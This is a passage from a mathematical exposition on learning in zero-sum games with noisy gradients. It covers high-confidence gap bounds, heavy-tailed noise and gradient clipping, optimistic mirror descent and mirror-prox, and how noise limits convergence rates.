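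Later work has also used bounded sets of comparators where the problem allows it. Xiao and Liu's 2026 theorem bounds a restricted gap. Calo and colleagues project the multipliers onto a box, which they can do because they know how large a multiplier must be to penalise a violation sufficiently. In average-reward planning, a comparable limit would depend on properties of the process that are typically unknown and hard to estimate, so the regularised method is more useful there.

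## From expected results to high confidence

The auxiliary-sequence proof bounds the expected gap of average play by 2√5·M/√T, or about 4.5M/√T, where M² bounds the expected squared norm of the joint noisy gradient. This expectation averages over all possible runs, but someone with a single run wants to know how far its gap can lie above that average.

### What an expected gap says about one run

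By Markov's inequality, the expected bound multiplied by 1/δ holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, this gives 447M/√T, and reducing it to the original expected bound takes 1/δ² = 10,000 times as many rounds.

Markov's inequality is the best bound that follows from the expected gap alone. For example, a gap that is 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 100ε in the other has mean ε, and Markov's inequality holds with equality at 100ε. A gap that builds up from many small errors cannot behave like this, so a better bound has to use some information about the size of the noise.

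### Bounded noise

Before it takes expectations, the auxiliary-sequence proof gives an inequality that holds on every run:

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ 2/(ηT) + (η/2T) Σ (‖F̂ₜ‖∗² + ‖Δₜ‖∗²) + (1/T) Σ ⟨Δₜ, qₜ − zₜ⟩.

Here F̂ₜ is the joint noisy gradient, Δₜ its error, zₜ the joint play and qₜ the auxiliary sequence. The last sum has expectation zero but can be positive on a single run. It contains no comparator, so one bound on it covers all comparators at once.

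Suppose every noisy gradient has norm at most M. Then ‖Δₜ‖∗ is at most 2M, and with the earlier step size the first two terms add up to at most 2√5·M/√T on every run. In the joint norm, every point of the decision set lies within √2 of the starting point, so qₜ and zₜ are at most 2√2 apart. Each term of the last sum is therefore at most b = 4√2·M in absolute value.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds such a sum. Its proof starts from the same round-by-round exponential bound as the corner-counting argument, E exp(λ Σ dₜ) ≤ exp(λ²b²T/2) for terms dₜ of size at most b. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential instead of to the sum itself, then yields P(Σ dₜ ≥ s) ≤ exp(λ²b²T/2 − λs). With the best choice, λ = s/(b²T), the right-hand side equals δ when s = b√(2T ln(1/δ)). Substituting b = 4√2·M shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

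gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ [2√5 + 8√(ln(1/δ))]·M/√T.

In the running example, let each player's gradient have its own independent error of ±1, and let play start at (0,0). The received gradients have size at most 2, so gradient descent has regret at most 2√T per player on these gradients, and the auxiliary sequences add √T per player. The leftover sum has 2T terms of size at most 2. By Azuma–Hoeffding, it is at most 4√(T ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, so the gap is at most (6 + 4√(ln(1/δ)))/√T. A gap of 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 21,000 rounds. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million only about doubles this, to 44,000. For the same gap at 99 per cent confidence, applying Markov's inequality to the earlier expected bound of 4.8/√T requires 23 million rounds.

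Correlation between the players' errors affects the high-confidence bound, although it did not affect the expected bound. If both players share one coin, their errors can add up within a round, and the leftover sum has T terms of size up to 4. This raises the number of rounds needed for 99 per cent confidence from 21,000 to about 33,000.

### Light-tailed noise

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the argument above does not cover it. Nemirovski and colleagues replace the limit by a light-tail condition on each player's noisy gradient G,

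E exp(‖G‖∗²/M_G²) ≤ e,

with a separate constant M_G for each player. The joint gradient then satisfies the same condition with a constant M that combines the two as before. The condition makes large gradients very rare: a norm above 3M has probability at most e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. Proposition 3.2 of the paper states that, for every Ω > 1,

P( gap(x̄, ȳ) > (8 + 2Ω)√5·M/√T ) ≤ 2 exp(−Ω).

A failure probability of δ corresponds to Ω = ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.01, Ω is 5.3 and the gap is at most 42M/√T. With δ = 10⁻⁶, Ω is 14.5 and the bound rises to 83M/√T.

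| Guarantee | Multiplier of M/√T, δ = 0.01 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 447 | 4.5 million |
| light tails, Proposition 3.2 | 42 | 83 |
| bounded noise, Azuma–Hoeffding | 22 | 34 |

M is the root-mean-square size of the gradient in the top row, the light-tail constant in the middle row and the largest possible gradient size in the bottom row. For the same noise, M is therefore usually largest in the bottom row.

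The multiplier grows like ln(1/δ) under light tails but only like √(ln(1/δ)) under bounded noise. The linear growth comes from the sums of squared norms, Σ ‖F̂ₜ‖∗² and Σ ‖Δₜ‖∗², which have no fixed upper bound under light tails. The leftover martingale contributes a term in √Ω in both cases. The proof's bound on the sums allows all the squares to be large on the same run, which rarely happens. A Bernstein-type inequality for the squares would leave only √(ln(1/δ)) in the leading term once T exceeds a multiple of ln(1/δ).

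The algebra in the paper's appendix gives 2 + Ω + 5.06√Ω, not 8 + 2Ω. The appendix expression is up to 2 per cent larger for Ω between about 3.6 and 10, and smaller elsewhere. At δ = 0.01, the multiplier becomes 42.4 instead of 41.6.

When the players in a matrix game sample their gradients, the noise is bounded, and Nemirovski and colleagues prove a sharper version. The gap exceeds its expected bound by more than 4ΩB/√T with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2), where B is the sum of the two players' largest gradient entries. If each player has 100 actions and the matrix entries lie between −1 and 1, B is 2 and the expected bound is 19.2/√T. A bound that fails with probability at most δ = 0.01 is larger by 24.3/√T, and one that fails with probability at most one in a million is larger by 42.1/√T.

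### Every comparator and every round

These guarantees hold for all comparators, but only at a single round T fixed in advance. A time-uniform guarantee holds at all rounds on the same run. Neither kind of uniformity implies the other. With bounded noise and a constant step size, the regret bounds for the player and the auxiliary sequence already hold at every round, so only the leftover martingale still needs a time-uniform bound. We write Sₜ for its sum after t rounds and assume for simplicity that its terms have size at most 1.

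The simplest method splits the failure probability δ across rounds, assigning δ/(t(t + 1)) to round t. These shares add up to δ, so the Azuma–Hoeffding bounds for all rounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This loosens the bound for round t by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(t(t + 1)/δ).

A maximal inequality gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that Sₜ changes little from one round to the next. The quantity exp(λSₜ − λ²t/2) starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. If we stop the run the first time this quantity reaches 1/δ, its expected value at that moment is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. With λ tuned to T, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Sₜ stays below √(2T ln(1/δ)) at every round up to T, the same bound that Azuma–Hoeffding gives for round T alone.

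That number is too large to be useful for early rounds. We can therefore apply Ville's inequality separately to blocks of rounds whose lengths double, allowing a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) for the block from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹. The table compares the resulting bounds on Sₜ for δ = 0.01.

| Bound on Sₜ holds | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| at one round fixed in advance | 303 | 3,035 |
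| at every round, by splitting δ | 679 | 8,030 |
| at every round, by doubling blocks | 571 | 4,725 |

A bound that holds at every round must grow faster than √t. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the winnings from a fair coin eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √t, so any bound of the form c√t fails at some round with probability one. The bound from the doubling blocks grows like √(t ln ln t), which is the best possible order.

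Stopping when the gap looks small requires this stronger guarantee, because the stopping round then depends on the noise. Suppose that in the running example the maximiser always plays 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the gap. The minimiser receives 0.1 ± 1 each round, estimates ȳ by averaging what it has received, and stops as soon as the estimate is within 0.01 of zero. The estimate is that close with probability 23 per cent at round 11 and 16 per cent at round 20. A rule that checks only at these two rounds stops wrongly on 33 per cent of runs, and a rule that checks at every round has many more chances to do so. A 99 per cent guarantee for each single round does not protect against this.

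If the user can compute the gap exactly, stopping is safe without any theorem, because the computed number is the gap of the current pair. Stopping can be unsafe when the user relies on a noisy estimate or on a theoretical bound proved for one fixed round. The word "anytime" in a paper's abstract does not guarantee a bound that holds at all rounds at once. *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Liu, 2025), for example, uses it to mean that the method does not need to know T.

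### Why rare, huge errors are different

Noise is heavy-tailed when large errors are too common to satisfy the light-tail condition. The usual assumption is that E‖ε‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ for some p between 1 and 2. This bounds the variance when p = 2 but allows it to be infinite when p < 2.

Bounded variance alone does not give a logarithmic dependence on δ. For example, an error that equals K or −K, each with probability 1/(2K²), and is otherwise 0 has variance 1. If K = √(T/δ), the probability of at least one nonzero error in T rounds is close to δ. A single nonzero error makes the average error over the run about K/T = 1/√(δT) in size, which is 10/√T for δ = 0.01 and 1,000/√T for δ = 10⁻⁶. For fair-coin errors of ±1, which have the same variance, Azuma–Hoeffding gives bounds of 3.0/√T and 5.3/√T at these two values of δ.

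The damage from a jump depends on the learner. Multiplicative weights chooses its plays using running totals of the losses, so a jump stays in the totals. In matching pennies with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the jump size K is 1,000. If the totals for heads and tails were nearly equal, a jump of this size makes the player show the same face almost every time. The two faces' losses differ by at most 2 per round, so the player needs about 500 rounds to correct the error, and the opponent can exploit it during that time. A jump does less damage to projected gradient descent on a bounded set, because it can move the player no further than the opposite end of the set.

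Sadiev, Danilova and colleagues (2023), in *High-Probability Bounds for Stochastic Optimization and Variational Inequalities*, prove a lower bound for plain stochastic gradient descent without a bounded set. They construct smooth, strongly convex minimisation problems with bounded variance on which the method, at every constant step size, needs at least on the order of σ/(μ√(εδ)) steps to get within a squared distance ε of the minimum with probability 1 − δ. Here μ is the strong convexity constant. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million multiplies this bound by 100. They expect similar examples for any method whose updates are linear in the noisy gradients.

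### Clipping and its bias

Clipping makes the update non-linear. It shortens every gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ and leaves the others alone:

clip(g, λ) = min(1, λ/‖g‖)·g.

Each clipped gradient is bounded, so the exponential inequalities apply again, but its mean may differ from the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient is 0.2 and the player receives 0.1 with probability 0.999 and 100.1 with probability 0.001. Clipping at 10 reduces the variance from about 10 to about 0.1, but it also reduces the mean from 0.2 to about 0.11, because it removes most of the rare large value's contribution.

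Sadiev and colleagues show that if the true gradient has norm at most λ/2, the bias of the clipped gradient is at most 2ᵖσᵖ/λᵖ⁻¹, and its expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most 18λ²⁻ᵖσᵖ. The bias bound holds because clipping can change the gradient only when the error ‖ε‖ exceeds λ/2, in which case ‖ε‖ is at most ‖ε‖ᵖ/(λ/2)ᵖ⁻¹. Raising the threshold λ therefore lowers the bound on the bias but raises the bound on the variance.

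To choose the threshold, add up the effects over T rounds for a decision set of radius R, writing ℓ for ln(1/δ) and ignoring constants:

- The bias contributes at most RTσᵖ/λᵖ⁻¹. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this holds for every comparator at once.
- The remaining error is a martingale difference. Azuma–Hoeffding would use only its largest size, 2λ. Bernstein's inequality for martingales also uses the variance and gives R√(Tλ²⁻ᵖσᵖℓ) + Rλℓ.

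All of these terms have the same size when λ = σ(T/ℓ)^(1/p). Dividing by T gives an average error of order

Rσ·(ln(1/δ)/T)^(1 − 1/p).

On a bounded set, the auxiliary sequence extends the martingale part to all comparators at no cost in the order. The squared clipped gradients in the regret bounds fit within the same order after retuning the step size. For p = 2 the threshold grows like √T and the rate is the familiar 1/√T. For smaller p the rate itself gets worse:

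| Finite moment p | Noise term shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

Clipping restores the logarithmic dependence on δ at every p above 1, but it cannot restore the 1/√T rate.

### Theorems for games

Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022), in *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved the first bounds of this kind for variational inequalities without light tails. They assume bounded variance and let the players choose any real vectors. One of their methods is clipped extragradient, which takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using a fresh noisy gradient at the trial point. If the joint gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and play starts within R of an equilibrium, it reaches accuracy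 ε with probability 1 − δ after a number of gradients of order

max( LR²/ε, σ²R²/ε² ),

up to logarithms of T and 1/δ. In 2023 Sadiev and colleagues extended the result to every p between 1 and 2. The second term becomes (σR/ε)^(p/(p−1)), which agrees with the rates in the table.

Since the decision set is unbounded, the proofs must first show by induction that, with high probability, all the points stay within a ball around the equilibrium. To make this hold for all rounds at once, they split δ over the rounds, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(6(T + 1)/δ). For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 15.6. Even so, the clipped method's bound can be better than the older one for light tails. According to Gorbunov and colleagues, the result of Juditsky and colleagues requires a number of rounds proportional to ln²(1/δ), while for p = 2 the clipped method requires a number proportional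 to the logarithm itself.

Both papers on clipping also analyse simultaneous gradient descent and ascent, but those theorems do not cover the running example. They assume that the joint gradient F satisfies ‖F(z)‖² ≤ ℓ_F⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ for some constant ℓ_F and equilibrium z⋆. For f(x,y) = xy, the joint gradient is (y, −x), so the right-hand side is always zero and the condition fails everywhere except at the equilibrium. Clipped extragradient does not need this assumption.

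These theorems also measure accuracy slightly differently from the duality gap, using the maximum of ⟨F(c), z − c⟩ over comparators c in a ball around the equilibrium. For a convex-concave game, this maximum is at most the duality gap restricted to the same ball, and the two are equal when f is bilinear. Juditsky and colleagues state the inequality the other way round, but f(x,y) = x²/2 − y²/2 is a counterexample, since its duality gap is (x² + y²)/2, twice the other measure. A bound on the maximum therefore does not by itself give the same bound on the duality gap. The usual proof does give it, because it first bounds the sum of the linearised regrets, which bounds both measures.

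Clipping can move a method's resting point even when there is no noise. Suppose a player minimises −3x + x²/2, clipping the gradient of the first part and handling the second part exactly. The minimum is at x = 3, but clipping the gradient from −3 to −1 moves the resting point to x = 1. *High-Probability Convergence for Composite and Distributed Stochastic Minimization and Variational Inequalities* (2023) addresses this problem by clipping the difference between the gradient and a reference vector. Once the reference is close to the true gradient at the solution, clipping hardly changes anything there. Sadiev's dissertation *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026), which brings these results together, describes the purpose of this shifted clipping as preserving the fixed point of the noiseless method. Methods that only project onto a convex set don't need the shift, because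 clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction and so leaves the resting point where it was.

Some evidence suggests that heavy-tailed noise occurs in practice. Gorbunov and colleagues measured gradient noise in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and found tails heavier than Gaussian. On a standard set of small images, clipped methods reached a best score of 19.65 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 67.37 for unclipped gradient descent and ascent. These games are not convex-concave, so the results support the noise assumption more than they test the theorems.

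### Sharper confidence terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on ordinary convex minimisation has shown that requiring high confidence can add much less error than older bounds suggest when the noise spreads over many directions. Let L be the noise level measured by the length of the error vector, and s the noise level along the worst fixed direction. The ratio L²/s² acts as an effective dimension. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, s is about L/10 and the ratio is about 100.

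The best earlier bound for clipped gradient descent with general p was of order L ln(1/δ)/T^(1 − 1/p), times the distance from the start to the minimum. Liu lowered the power of the logarithm to 1 − 1/p and reduced its coefficient from L to s^(1/p)·L^(1 − 1/p). The improvement comes from a better use of Freedman's inequality, a relative of Bernstein's, and from tighter estimates of the clipping error. Liu also proved lower bounds in which the coefficient is only s. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp High-Probability Statistical Rates for Heavy-Tailed Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, closed this gap with a new method, using an automated research system for nearly all of the work. In the regime where the heavy-tailed noise dominates, the optimal error is of order

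D·[A + s·ln(3/δ)^(1 − 1/p)]/T^(1 − 1/p), with A = s(L²/s²)^(1 − 1/p),

where D bounds the distance from the start to the minimum.

Ignoring constants, for p = 1.5, L = 1, s = 0.1 and δ = 10^(-6), the factor multiplying D/T^(1/3) is about 15 in the older bound, 1.0 in Liu's and 0.7 in the optimal one. Confidence now accounts for about a third of the total. The optimal method is not yet practical because it maintains a mixture of Gaussian densities whose representation can grow exponentially with the dimension.

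A player in a game cannot use this result directly, because the regret inequality of Zhang and colleagues is pointwise. It holds for each fixed comparator, which is enough for minimisation, but the duality gap requires a bound that holds for all comparators at once. A union bound over a net would provide this, but would add a term that grows with the dimension of the decision set. This term may matter little when the noise is spread evenly over all dimensions, but could cancel much of the gain when the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

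### Keeping the best of several runs

A user who can measure the gap can reach high confidence more simply by making k independent runs and keeping the one with the smallest gap. By Markov's inequality, each run's gap is at most twice the bound on its expected value with probability at least 1/2, so the probability that all k runs exceed this level is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Seven runs suffice for a failure probability of δ = 0.01, and twenty suffice for δ = 10⁻⁶.

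Splitting T rounds into seven runs raises the bound on each run's expected gap by a factor of √7. With probability above 99 per cent, the best run has a gap of at most 24M/√T. With twenty runs, the bound is 40M/√T and the probability of failure is one in a million. Both bounds are about half of those in Proposition 3.2, even though this method needs only a finite expected squared gradient and no clipping. When the noise is bounded and small, a single long run can have a better guarantee. In the running example, seven runs need about 65,000 rounds in total to reach a gap of 0.1, compared with 21,000 for a single run.

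Averaging the outputs of the runs is less reliable than selecting one of them. The gap is a convex function of the pair (x, y), so the gap of the averaged output is at most the average of the gaps, but one very bad run can still make the averaged output bad, whereas selection discards that run.

If the user can only estimate the gaps, and each estimate is within τ of the truth, the selected run is at most 2τ worse than the best one. The smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the selected run's gap needs a new estimate from fresh samples. Nemirovski and colleagues used a similar selection in their minimisation experiments. From one run they formed averages over the last 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, picked the two most promising with a small new sample and chose between them with a much larger one. The 2⁻ᵏ calculation does not apply here because the candidates came from the same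 run.

If the game has a unique equilibrium and an expected bound on the distance to it, we can select an output without measuring the gap. Suppose more than half of the outputs lie within r of the equilibrium. Any two of these are within 2r of each other, so at least one output has more than half of all outputs within 2r of it. Every output with this property is within 2r of an output that lies within r of the equilibrium, so it is within 3r of the equilibrium. If each run lands within r with probability at least 3/4, the chance that half or more miss falls exponentially with the number of runs. Sadiev and colleagues credit Davis and co-authors with using this kind of robust distance estimation in 2021 to get high-probability bounds for strongly convex minimisation.

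## How gradient noise changes the rate

The guarantees so far for average play shrink like 1/√T, even with exact gradients. In a smooth game, where a small move by either player changes the gradients only slightly, two learners with exact gradients can shrink the gap like 1/T. With noisy gradients, the rate returns to 1/√T once the run is long enough.

### Using the last gradient as a forecast

The √T regret bound for gradient descent allows for an opponent who makes every gradient a surprise. An opponent who is also learning moves only a little per round, so the last gradient is a good forecast of the next one. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, build this forecast into mirror descent. In their optimistic mirror descent, the player keeps a second sequence of points rₜ besides its plays, and each round has two steps:

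1. Play the xₜ that minimises η⟨gₜ₋₁, x⟩ + V(rₜ₋₁, x), as if the last gradient were about to come again.
2. After receiving gₜ, go back to rₜ₋₁ and move to the rₜ that minimises η⟨gₜ, x⟩ + V(rₜ₋₁, x).

With Euclidean distance and no constraints, the two steps combine into xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁. With entropy and a constant step size, they give optimistic Hedge, which is multiplicative weights with the latest loss vector counted twice.

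Mirror-prox, an older method due to Nemirovski, uses a measured gradient in place of the forecast. As in the extragradient method, both players take a trial step from the current pair rₜ₋₁ to a point wₜ, then take the real step from rₜ₋₁ using the gradients at wₜ. The output is the average of the trial points. Each round requires two gradients per player instead of one. Rakhlin and Sridharan show that mirror-prox is optimistic mirror descent with the gradient at rₜ₋₁ as the forecast.

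In the running example with start (0.5, 0.5) and step size 0.1, mirror-prox's trial step leads to (0.45, 0.55), as plain gradient descent and ascent would. This raises the squared distance to the equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.505. The real step leads to (0.445, 0.545), where the squared distance is 0.495, so mirror-prox ends closer to the equilibrium than it started.

### How the movement terms cancel

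Let F be the joint gradient and c a pair of comparators. The two steps of mirror-prox satisfy

η⟨F(wₜ), wₜ − c⟩ ≤ V(rₜ₋₁, c) − V(rₜ, c) + (η²/2)‖F(wₜ) − F(rₜ₋₁)‖∗² − ½‖wₜ − rₜ₋₁‖².

Plain mirror descent has (η²/2)‖F‖∗² in place of the last two terms. Here the bound includes the forecast error instead of the full size of F, and it subtracts a term that grows with the distance the players move. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, the forecast error is at most L‖wₜ − rₜ₋₁‖, so for η ≤ 1/L the subtracted term is at least as large as the error term. The divergences cancel in pairs as before. With η = 1/L, the gap of the averaged trial points is at most L/T times the largest value of V(r₀, c).

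For f(x,y) = xy, L = 1 and the largest divergence from (0.5, 0.5) is ½(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. The bound therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 23 rounds, or 46 gradients per player. The bound for gradient descent required 900 rounds from the same start.

Two players running optimistic Hedge exchange no trial points, and the cancellation runs between their separate regret bounds. Consider a matrix game with n actions per player and entries between −1 and 1. A lemma of Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, gives

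R_X(u) ≤ (ln n)/η + η Σ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖∞² − (1/(4η)) Σ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖₁²,

and the same for the maximiser with the roles exchanged. The minimiser's gradient changes only when the maximiser moves, and by no more than the maximiser moves: ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖₁. So the positive sum in the minimiser's bound is at most η times the maximiser's squared movement, apart from the first round, when there is no earlier gradient to compare with. The maximiser's own bound subtracts 1/(4η) times the same movement. At η = 1/2 the two cancel exactly. What remains is

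R_X(u) + R_Y(v) ≤ 4 ln n + 1 for every u, v and T.

In the earlier game with 100 actions per player and entries between 0 and 1, this gives a gap of at most 9.7/T. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes 195 rounds, compared with about 3,700 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

Tsuchiya also proves that the leading term is exact for this algorithm with these step sizes, because the sum of regrets approaches 4 ln n in some games. When the players have very different numbers of actions, they can choose better step sizes if each knows the other's number. For example, if one player has two actions and the other has a million, the bound on the sum falls from 30 to 14.

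A bound on the sum of the regrets does not by itself bound each one, because one could be large and the other very negative. Smaller steps, with η below 1/2, make it possible to bound each regret. The bound on the sum then includes a negative multiple of the total squared movement. Since the players' largest regrets cannot add up to less than zero, this movement must be bounded. Each player's gradients therefore change by a bounded total amount, which bounds each regret. At η = 1/4, the bound is (20/3) ln n + 5/12 per player.

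Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, identified a form of regret bound that makes fast convergence possible. It consists of a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in the gradients, minus a multiple of the squared changes in the player's own strategy. The players may run different algorithms as long as each has a bound of this form with suitable constants. Plain mirror descent does not, because its bound contains the squared gradients instead of their squared changes.

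### If the opponent does not cooperate

An opponent who follows some other rule supplies no negative term. The gradients may then change by a fixed amount every round, and with a constant step size the regret bound grows linearly in T. A safe method has to shorten its steps when its gradient predictions are inaccurate.

Rakhlin and Sridharan set the step size from the forecast errors so far, which limits the regret against any opponent to √T times a logarithm. The optimistic player's regret is much smaller against an opponent who moves slowly, and is only of order log T if that opponent uses ordinary mirror descent with steps of order 1/√T. *Let's be Honest* (Kangarshahi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2018) removes both the worst-case logarithm and the need to know T in advance. The players start with a cooperative method. If a player's latest regret is larger than cooperation should allow, that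 player deliberately plays a best response as a signal, and both then switch to a robust method for an agreed number of rounds. Each player's regret is of order log T under cooperation and √T otherwise.

Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, obtain a bounded sum of regrets under cooperation without telling the algorithm what kind of game it faces. If the opponent deviates, the player keeps a regret of order √T in a bilinear game, and of order (log T)/λ in a game that is strongly convex-concave with constant λ. They add κ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) to each gradient, with κ equal to the bound on the gradients divided by the diameter of the decision set. By the identity

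2⟨xₜ − xₜ₋₁, xₜ − u⟩ = ‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₋₁ − u‖² + ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²,

this correction puts −(κ/2) Σ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² into the regret bound at the price of a constant, so an optimistic algorithm that lacked the negative term acquires it. Yu and Zhao developed the idea with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The full algorithm runs about log T learners side by side, one for each guess at the curvature, but needs only one gradient per round.

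Step sizes can also adapt to unknown constants. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) proves bounded regret for each player against any bounded set of comparators, in a class of games that includes the convex-concave ones. For matrix games, *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) bounds each player's regret by a multiple of the payoff range times the logarithm of the number of actions, using an algorithm that doesn't need to know the payoff scale. Deviations by the opponent and corrupted feedback add a term that grows with the square root of their total size. If the errors have constant size in every round, their total is proportional to T, so the regret bound again grows as √T.

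In *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove that regret can stay bounded forever in finite games with any number of players, using forecasts from several past gradients instead of one. According to *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), ordinary optimistic Hedge also has a bound that does not grow with T in such games, but it was unclear how that bound depends on the number of actions. The generality of the result by Abbadi and colleagues leads to a large bound in two-player zero-sum games. With 100 actions each, their bound is about 67,600 per player, and ordinary multiplicative weights has a smaller one for roughly the first 500 million rounds. Their result also requires exact gradients. They note that without exact gradients, standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

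### The rate under noise

Suppose both players keep their strategies fixed, but their gradients carry independent errors of root-mean-square size σ. The difference between two successive noisy gradients then has an expected square of 2σ², and no movement term offsets it. Over T rounds, these differences add a multiple of ησ²T to the regret bound. Limiting this addition to order √T requires a step size η of order 1/√T, which makes the starting term, proportional to 1/η, grow like √T as well.

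Juditsky and colleagues work this out for mirror-prox with noisy gradients. Both gradients in a round are noisy, and the one at the trial point needs a fresh sample. Their theorem uses five constants:

- Ω measures the decision set: Ω²/2 is the largest divergence from the starting point, which must be the minimiser of ω. It is 1 for a unit Euclidean ball and √(2 ln n) for a simplex.
- L and M describe the game through ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖∗ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ + M. L is the smooth part, while M allows for jumps. Adding |x| to the running example, for instance, makes the minimiser's gradient jump by 2 at x = 0, so M = 2.
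- σ² bounds the expected squared size of the error in the joint gradient.
- μ bounds the size of the error's mean, or bias. It is zero for the noise considered so far.

For a constant step size η ≤ 1/(√3·L), the average of the trial points satisfies

E[gap] ≤ Ω²/(ηT) + (7η/2)(M² + 2σ²) + 2μΩ.

The proof combines the cancellation above with the auxiliary sequence, so the bound covers every comparator. Squaring a sum of a smooth part, a jump and the noise costs a factor of 3, which is why the largest step is 1/(√3·L) instead of 1/L. The recommended step size is

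η = min{ 1/(√3·L), Ω√(2/(7T(M² + 2σ²))) },

and it gives

E[gap] ≤ (7/4)Ω²L/T + 7Ω√((M² + 2σ²)/(3T)) + 2μΩ.

The paper's corollary takes the larger of the first two terms, while this formula adds them. The corollary's version does not follow from the theorem, whose bound can be about a fifth higher than the corollary's when the two terms are of similar size. Either way, the error is of order L/T + (M + σ)/√T for unbiased noise and a decision set of fixed size.

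No algorithm can improve on this order when the dimension is large compared with the number of steps. In that setting, Juditsky and colleagues cite a lower bound from Nemirovski and Yudin of a constant times L/T + (M + σ)/√T, which includes the earlier σ/√T bound for Euclidean balls.

If the errors also satisfy the earlier light-tail condition with constant σ, the gap exceeds the bound on its expectation by more than 3.5ΛΩσ/√T with probability at most exp(−Λ²/3) + exp(−ΛT). If we allow a failure probability of δ = 0.01, the excess is at most about 13Ωσ/√T, and for δ = 10⁻⁶ it is at most about 22.5Ωσ/√T. This excess grows like √(ln(1/δ)), so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), rather than to ln²(1/δ), the rate given in the comparison by Gorbunov and colleagues.

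### Where noise takes over

Ignoring constants, the terms L/T and σ/√T are equal at T = (L/σ)². The table shows both terms for L = 10, σ = 1 and M = 0.

| Rounds T | Smooth term L/T | Noise term σ/√T | Noise as share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 99% |

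At T = 10,000, noise accounts for 10/11 of the error. Doubling the number of rounds to 20,000 reduces the error by only 31 per cent. With the theorem's constants and Ω = 1, the noise term exceeds the smooth term even earlier, after about nine rounds.

Mirror-prox still helps under noise when the game is steep but the gradients are fairly accurate. In this example, at T = 10,000, its guarantee is 0.011, while the earlier guarantee for noisy mirror descent, which is of order (L + M + σ)/√T, is 0.11. Mirror descent would need a million rounds to guarantee 0.011.

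When the noise is as large as the gradients, mirror-prox has no advantage over gradient descent. In the running example with errors of ±1 for each player, Ω = √2 and σ = √2, so the theorem's bound is about 10.6/√T. To guarantee a gap of 0.1, mirror-prox needs 11,200 rounds with two gradients each, while gradient descent needs about 2,330 rounds with one gradient each under the sharper auxiliary-sequence bound.

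The step size must also depend on the noise. For L = 10, σ = 1, Ω = 1 and T = 10,000, the recommended step size η is 0.0038, about one fifteenth of the largest permitted step, and the bound on the gap is 0.053. With the largest permitted step, the bound never falls below 0.40, no matter how long the algorithm runs.

### Batches save rounds, not samples

A player can average b independent noisy gradients at each point. In Euclidean geometry this divides σ² by b, and the error becomes L/T + σ/√(bT). The noise term depends only on the product bT, which is the number of samples at each of the two points in a round. For a fixed number of samples, a larger batch leaves the noise term unchanged and increases the smooth one. With L = 10, σ = 1 and 20,000 gradient samples per player:

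| Batch size | Rounds | Smooth term | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Batches of ten are worthwhile if ten machines can compute gradients in parallel, since they cut the number of rounds by a factor of ten while the error less than doubles. Batches of 100 waste most of their samples. If one machine computes all the gradients in sequence, batching doesn't reduce the time spent computing them. On a simplex, where noise is measured by its largest entry, averaging b gradients may also reduce σ² only by a factor of order b/ln n, rather than b.

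### Variance reduction for finite sums

Sometimes the payoff is an average of n known functions, one per data point, and the noise comes only from picking one at random. An exact gradient is then available at the price of n component gradients. Variance reduction pays this price occasionally. The players compute the exact joint gradient F(s) at a snapshot s, and in later rounds use

Fᵢ(z) − Fᵢ(s) + F(s)

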